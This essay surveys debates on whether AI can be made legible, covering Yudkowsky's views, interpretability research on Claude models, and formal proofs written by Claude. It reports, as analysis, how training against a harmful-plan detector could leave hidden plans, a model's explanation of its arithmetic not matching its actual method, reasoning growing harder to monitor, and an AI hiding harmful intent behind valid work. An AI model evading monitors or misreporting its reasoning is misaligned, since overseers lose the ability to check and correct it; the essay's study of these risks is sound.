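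Of 100 such parents, about 25 have two boys, 50 have one of each and 25 have two girls. All 25 parents of two boys mention a boy, but only about 25 of the 50 parents with one of each do, because they could equally well mention the girl. The probability is therefore 25 in 50, or 1/2. If somebody had instead asked each parent, "Is at least one a boy?", 75 would have said yes, and the probability would be 25 in 75, or 1/3. Anyone who answers 1/3 to the original puzzle has assumed that parents with one of each always mention the boy.

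Jaynes's book convinced Yudkowsky that a design had to do more than seem like a good idea. He threw out his old theories and resolved to use only designs he understood so well that he could see no other way to do the job. He then began trying to extend probability theory and decision theory to minds that modify themselves.

In the 1990s he had wanted parts that the AI could read, but now he wanted a theory that explained why the parts would work. A neural network could in principle meet the new standard. In another essay of 2008, he described a running robot controlled by about 20 simulated neurons, each with its own equation, and stressed that its builders knew exactly how the network worked. He thought clever marketing had made logic and neural networks look like the only two options, despite alternatives such as Bayesian networks, so that each failure of one seemed to count in favour of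 the other.

He even thought a trained network was in one respect easier to analyse than a logic program, because more of the work happened inside the computer and less in the head of the person who typed in the facts. But he did not foresee how far training would go, and he conceded in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had already passed the point he expected networks of its type to reach.

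### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

In 1998 Yudkowsky had objected that neural networks were hard to improve. By 2022 they were improving rapidly, and he objected instead that nobody could check their goals. *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, appears on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In it he complains that nobody knows what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", the grids of numbers that hold a network's weights.

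He also did not think reading the matrices would be enough. If researchers discovered that an AI was planning to kill them, they still wouldn't know how to build one that wasn't. Using that discovery to train the network could make matters worse. Suppose a network can represent a harmful plan in 100 ways, and developers have a tool that can detect 90 of them. If they train the network until the detector never goes off, they may remove those 90 and leave the other 10. The detector then won't go off even if the network is still forming harmful plans.

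The mathematical research did not produce an alternative to the matrices. *AGI Ruin* admits that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown. This failure doesn't prove that no theory exists, but it makes it harder to argue that the field passed over a readable design that was nearly ready.

### Learning algorithms, knowledge and goals

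People who say they want a readable AI may mean that they want to read how it learns, what it has learned, or what it is trying to achieve.

| System | Learning algorithm | Knowledge | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Little learning; people entered most of the knowledge | Readable | Set by each query |
| EURISKO | Readable, though it rewrote parts of itself | Readable | Readable scores, which H59 exploited |
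| Seed AI, as planned | Readable at first | Readable at first | Readable, and meant to survive every rewrite |
| Large language model | Readable and fairly short | Mostly unreadable | Mostly unreadable |

A commenter on an essay by Cole Wyeth, a researcher in the theory of intelligence, used this distinction to ask what Yudkowsky could have had in mind. If the AI's source code contains facts such as "tires are usually black", somebody has to write down all such facts about the world, as Lenat tried to do, and the code becomes too long and tangled to follow. If it doesn't, the code must describe a method of learning them. That method might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, which Yudkowsky counted among the inscrutable systems.

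Participants in a LessWrong discussion in August 2025 suggested two ways a powerful AI might be readable. One is a learning algorithm that stores what it learns in a known format. It might store a billion concepts, too many for anyone to read, but a person could look up any one of them and know what each part did. Yudkowsky's mindstuff was supposed to work this way. Webmind also used a known format, but its developers still found its overall behaviour hard to explain.

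The other suggestion is to require only that an AI's goals be readable, since an AI cleverer than people will know things they can't follow anyway. People can know that Deep Blue was trying to win at chess without understanding every position it considered, because its programmers wrote the goal and winning at chess has an exact definition. But a goal such as "keep people safe" has to refer to people, and in a trained network the concept of a person is somewhere among the unreadable weights. *AGI Ruin* makes the related point that developers can train a network on its inputs and rewards but have no known way to direct its goals at particular things in the world. So for most goals that matter, someone would have to read at least part of the AI's knowledge too.

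### The case that intelligence can be understood

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers now grow AIs instead of designing them. In an online supplement, *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, they deny that this is because intelligence is beyond understanding. Philosophers and scientists once wrongly thought chemistry could never explain life. Intelligence also shows signs of an underlying order. Much the same genes gave people the brains to chip handaxes and later to invent nuclear reactors, which would be a strange coincidence if each task needed its own principles.

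They add that researchers have already answered some questions that sound philosophical, such as why a simple explanation is better than a complicated one. One answer is to judge a hypothesis by how many bits it takes to state it and then describe the data with its help. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails for 100 tosses. "It alternates, starting with heads" might take 20 bits and describes every toss. "A witch decides each toss" might take only 10 bits, but it fits any result equally well, so listing the tosses takes another 100 bits, for a total of 110. By this measure, witchcraft is the worse explanation even though it is shorter to state.

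A designer can use the measure to choose between two hypotheses, but not to come up with the better one in a reasonable time, which is most of the difficulty of building an intelligent machine.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Deep Blue, a hand-written program that was superhuman at chess and that people understood completely. It is a fair example of what readable code could do in a narrow field, but hand-written chess programs did not stay ahead. Stockfish, one of the strongest, added a neural network in 2020 to judge positions, and its developers later removed the hand-written formula that had done the same job.

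They concede that ChatGPT may have no complete short description, since the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over a thousand places in the network. They compare intelligence to fire, which chemists understand even though nobody can predict which splinter of a log will be the first ember to float away. But a developer who wants to know whether a particular AI will betray its users is asking about a single system. A general theory of intelligence might answer that question, or the answer might depend on details as accidental as those that determine which ember floats away first.

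### Labels, size and subject matter

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the alternatives were ever more readable. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) applies Yudkowsky's argument against Lisp tokens to Pearl's networks. In a standard example, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks clear because its nodes are labelled, but the same mathematics could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work. Without labels, a person would have to find out what each node represents by observing when it becomes active, as with a neural network.

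Wentworth thought it almost lucky that neural networks were winning, because nobody could mistake them for something they understood. A node labeled "tree" might actually respond to anything green, and people would be less likely to check because of the label.

One commenter agreed with the argument but thought the title overstated it, because a model's size also affects how easy it is to decipher. A probabilistic model that solves a problem with five unlabelled nodes is easier to decipher than a neural network that needs 5,000. But if the probabilistic model needs a trillion nodes and the network needs a quadrillion, both are hopeless to decipher. A legible design therefore keeps its advantage only if it stays small, and a system that contains as much knowledge as a language model probably would not.

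In 2023 a LessWrong writer who uses the name 1a3orn went further and argued that matrices might be the best case available:

1. Every general intelligence anyone has seen, in animals or machines, consists of a huge number of simple connected units, so general intelligence probably requires them.
2. Among such systems, networks on digital computers are the easiest to study. Researchers can read every number, copy the network and repeat an experiment exactly, none of which they can do with living neurons.
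3. What makes a language model hard to read is its subject. Text can be about anything, so any system that predicted it equally well would be as hard to understand.
4. Looking for a more readable kind of AI is therefore probably a distraction from learning to read this one.

The first step relies on a small sample. Evolution works by small changes, and it may have favoured connected units because they tolerate such changes. An engineer need not be limited to designs with that tolerance, and can use wheels even though evolution produced legs.

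Another critic objected that if researchers can eventually translate a network into something readable, then a readable program that does the same job must exist, and people could try to write it directly. 1a3orn answered that knowing a program exists does not help anyone find it. For example, many networks use units that are either off or pass on their input, and each pattern of on and off units corresponds to one simple formula. One can therefore rewrite such a network as a long series of yes-or-no questions leading to these formulas. But 300 units have up to 2^300 patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A search for the right series of questions might therefore never finish, even though training can find the network.

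This is a strong reply about the history, because it explains why people who tried to write the knowledge directly fell so far behind. It doesn't establish the third step, since a network could be complicated partly because its subject is and partly because training produced a needlessly messy way of handling it.

### A short program that grows into a long one

*Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) accepts that a fairly short program for intelligence probably exists, but expects it to become unreadable as it learns. One reason is a result proved in 2006 by Shane Legg, who had helped Voss to criticize Novamente. Legg's proof uses a trick that works on any program for predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s:

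1. Take any predictor, for example one that guesses 0 first and afterwards always repeats the last digit.
2. Write a second program that runs the predictor at each step and outputs the opposite of its guess. Here the guesses are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 0, 1, 0.
3. The predictor is wrong every time, although the second program is only slightly longer than the predictor.
4. So every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. To learn all sequences up to a given complexity, a predictor must be about that complex.

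Wyeth's other reason is that a mind that compresses its knowledge efficiently would tend to look like noise from outside. If a file contains a visible pattern, someone can use it to shorten the file, so a file that is as short as possible has no visible patterns left and looks like noise.

Neither argument proves that a powerful AI must be opaque. Legg measured complexity by the length of the shortest program, but a very long program can still be readable piece by piece, as Cyc was. His awkward sequences are also designed to defeat a particular predictor, and the world may contain few of them. A designer could also accept a larger, less compressed program that keeps some patterns to help human readers. The arguments do rule out one hope of the 1990s, that a program could stay short while becoming able to predict almost anything.

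Wyeth also doubts that starting with an elegant program would make the result safe once the program had rewritten itself into something like noise. Safety depends on what the program optimizes, which a clear learning algorithm may not reveal. Developers of language models, for example, know exactly which score the training improves but not what the trained network has learned to optimize. Yudkowsky had also expected a seed AI to rewrite itself beyond human understanding, so he wanted a theory of self-modification that could show in advance that its goals would survive.

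### Looking inside a language model

Interpretability researchers try to read trained networks. They first hoped to find a neuron for each concept, but there was no such mapping. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains that a breakthrough in 2023 came from looking instead for combinations of neurons, the distributed representations that connectionists had described in the 1980s. A network of only 512 neurons has 130,816 possible pairs, and far more groups of three or more.

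In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used combinations of this kind to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, arrived at particular answers. Their method had five steps:

1. They trained a second network to imitate part of the computation in each of the model's layers. It had 30 million units, called features, of which only a few were active at a time, so each was more likely to have a single meaning.
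2. They labelled a feature by looking at the texts that activated it.
3. For one question at a time, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer. Whatever the imitation got wrong went into the diagram as an unexplained error.
4. They removed the weak influences and grouped similar features by hand.
5. They went back to the original model, artificially strengthened or suppressed some features, and observed whether its answer changed as the diagram implied.

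The team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So it had used the intermediate step, although it never wrote "Texas". The diagram also showed a weaker, direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was reasoning and using a shortcut at the same time.

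The team also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. But when the team asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

In the dispute about opacity, the Dallas diagram supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because it shows an orderly chain of steps that a person can follow and change. The network's roundabout method of addition counts against the third step of 1a3orn's argument. Addition is simple enough that a processor does it with a few rules, so the roundabout method must come from how the network learned.

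Most of the model remained unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even then their diagrams captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. They took as given which earlier words the model drew on at each point, without explaining how it selected them. In the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, an imitation of a smaller model, run entirely on its own, chose the same next word as the original only about half the time.

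Later work also made the labels look less reliable. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapped the same model and got different features, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. On practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

Two leading teams have since given up complete understanding as their main aim. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their group at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards catching and explaining unwanted behaviour in current models.

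A newer tool reads single concepts without tracing the whole computation. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in a layer's activity would affect what the model writes, averages these effects over many pieces of text, and uses the result to translate the activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting the activity into groups and largely discarding those that gave poor readings. For example, if three groups give effects of 2, 2.2 and −6, their average is −0.6, which has the wrong sign. Without the last group, the average is 2.1. The improved lens found intermediate steps like "Texas" more reliably.

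Such tools are becoming more necessary. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Exact proofs from an unreadable author

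People can sometimes trust what an opaque system produces without reading the system. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

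Programmers usually look for such bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Suppose a table has ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, and the program reads entry *i* whenever *i* ≤ 10. The condition should be *i* < 10, because there is no entry 10. If *i* can take any of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) values, only *i* = 10 exposes the mistake, and a billion random tests would miss it about four times in five. A proof has to cover every value, so nobody can complete one until the mistake is fixed. After the fix, the proof has two cases. If *i* is below 10, the entry exists, and otherwise the program reads nothing.

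RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into exact specifications and proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Claude worked on compiled machine code for RISC-V processors, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it corrected the code and wrote a new proof. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

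This works without anyone having to trust Claude. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it thoroughly. It is also purely symbolic, and the rigidity that made expert systems brittle is useful in a checker, which should never accept a step that is only nearly right.

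Mathematicians now rely on the same arrangement. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, in about 17 million lines of Lean, another language for checkable proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean's checker has several independently written versions, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that Claude had already produced a checkable 13-million-line version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

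These proofs are legible only in a limited sense. A person can follow any step, but reading Claude's 180 million lines at one line a second would take 25 years of full-time work. People have to read the specification instead, and a mistake there can make a valid proof worthless. For example, a checker would accept a proof of "If *i* is below 0, the program never reads outside the table" even for the faulty program, because *i* is never below 0. Basing the specifications on existing tests reduced this danger. The guarantees still cover only the stated properties, for programs that do one thing at a time in a simulated version of Linux. Metz (2026), in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

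Above all, a proof about a library doesn't prove anything about Claude. The checker gives the same verdict on the same text whoever wrote it, which is why people can rely on it, but also why the verdict carries no information about the author's goals. An AI that wanted to help and one that was waiting for a chance to do harm could submit identical proofs. Most of what people ask of an AI also has no exact specification. A checker can confirm that a program stays within its memory, but nobody can write down in logic what makes a plan for reorganizing a hospital good.

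The network itself is also a program, so one could try to prove things about it directly. This would require a formal definition of something like "does not deceive its users", which nobody has. Even with a definition, the proof could be extremely hard. The Collatz rule, for example, halves a positive whole number if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds 1, and then repeats. Anyone can read this rule, but for decades mathematicians were unable to settle whether every starting number eventually reaches 1. Starting from 27, the sequence takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232.

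Defenders of legible AI conclude that engineers should build a system from parts they can prove things about, instead of training billions of weights and trying to prove them safe afterwards. Claude's proofs weaken this argument a little, because Claude proved things about compiled software libraries even though most software is not written with verification in mind. But people had designed those libraries in orderly pieces for known purposes, which is not true of a trained network.

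An opaque AI might write the legible AI that people failed to write in the 1990s, much as AlphaEvolve's networks write ordinary code. No AI has done this for anything close to general intelligence. People could inspect any part of such a program, but it would probably be far too long to read in full, and a checker could help only if they first specified good behaviour.
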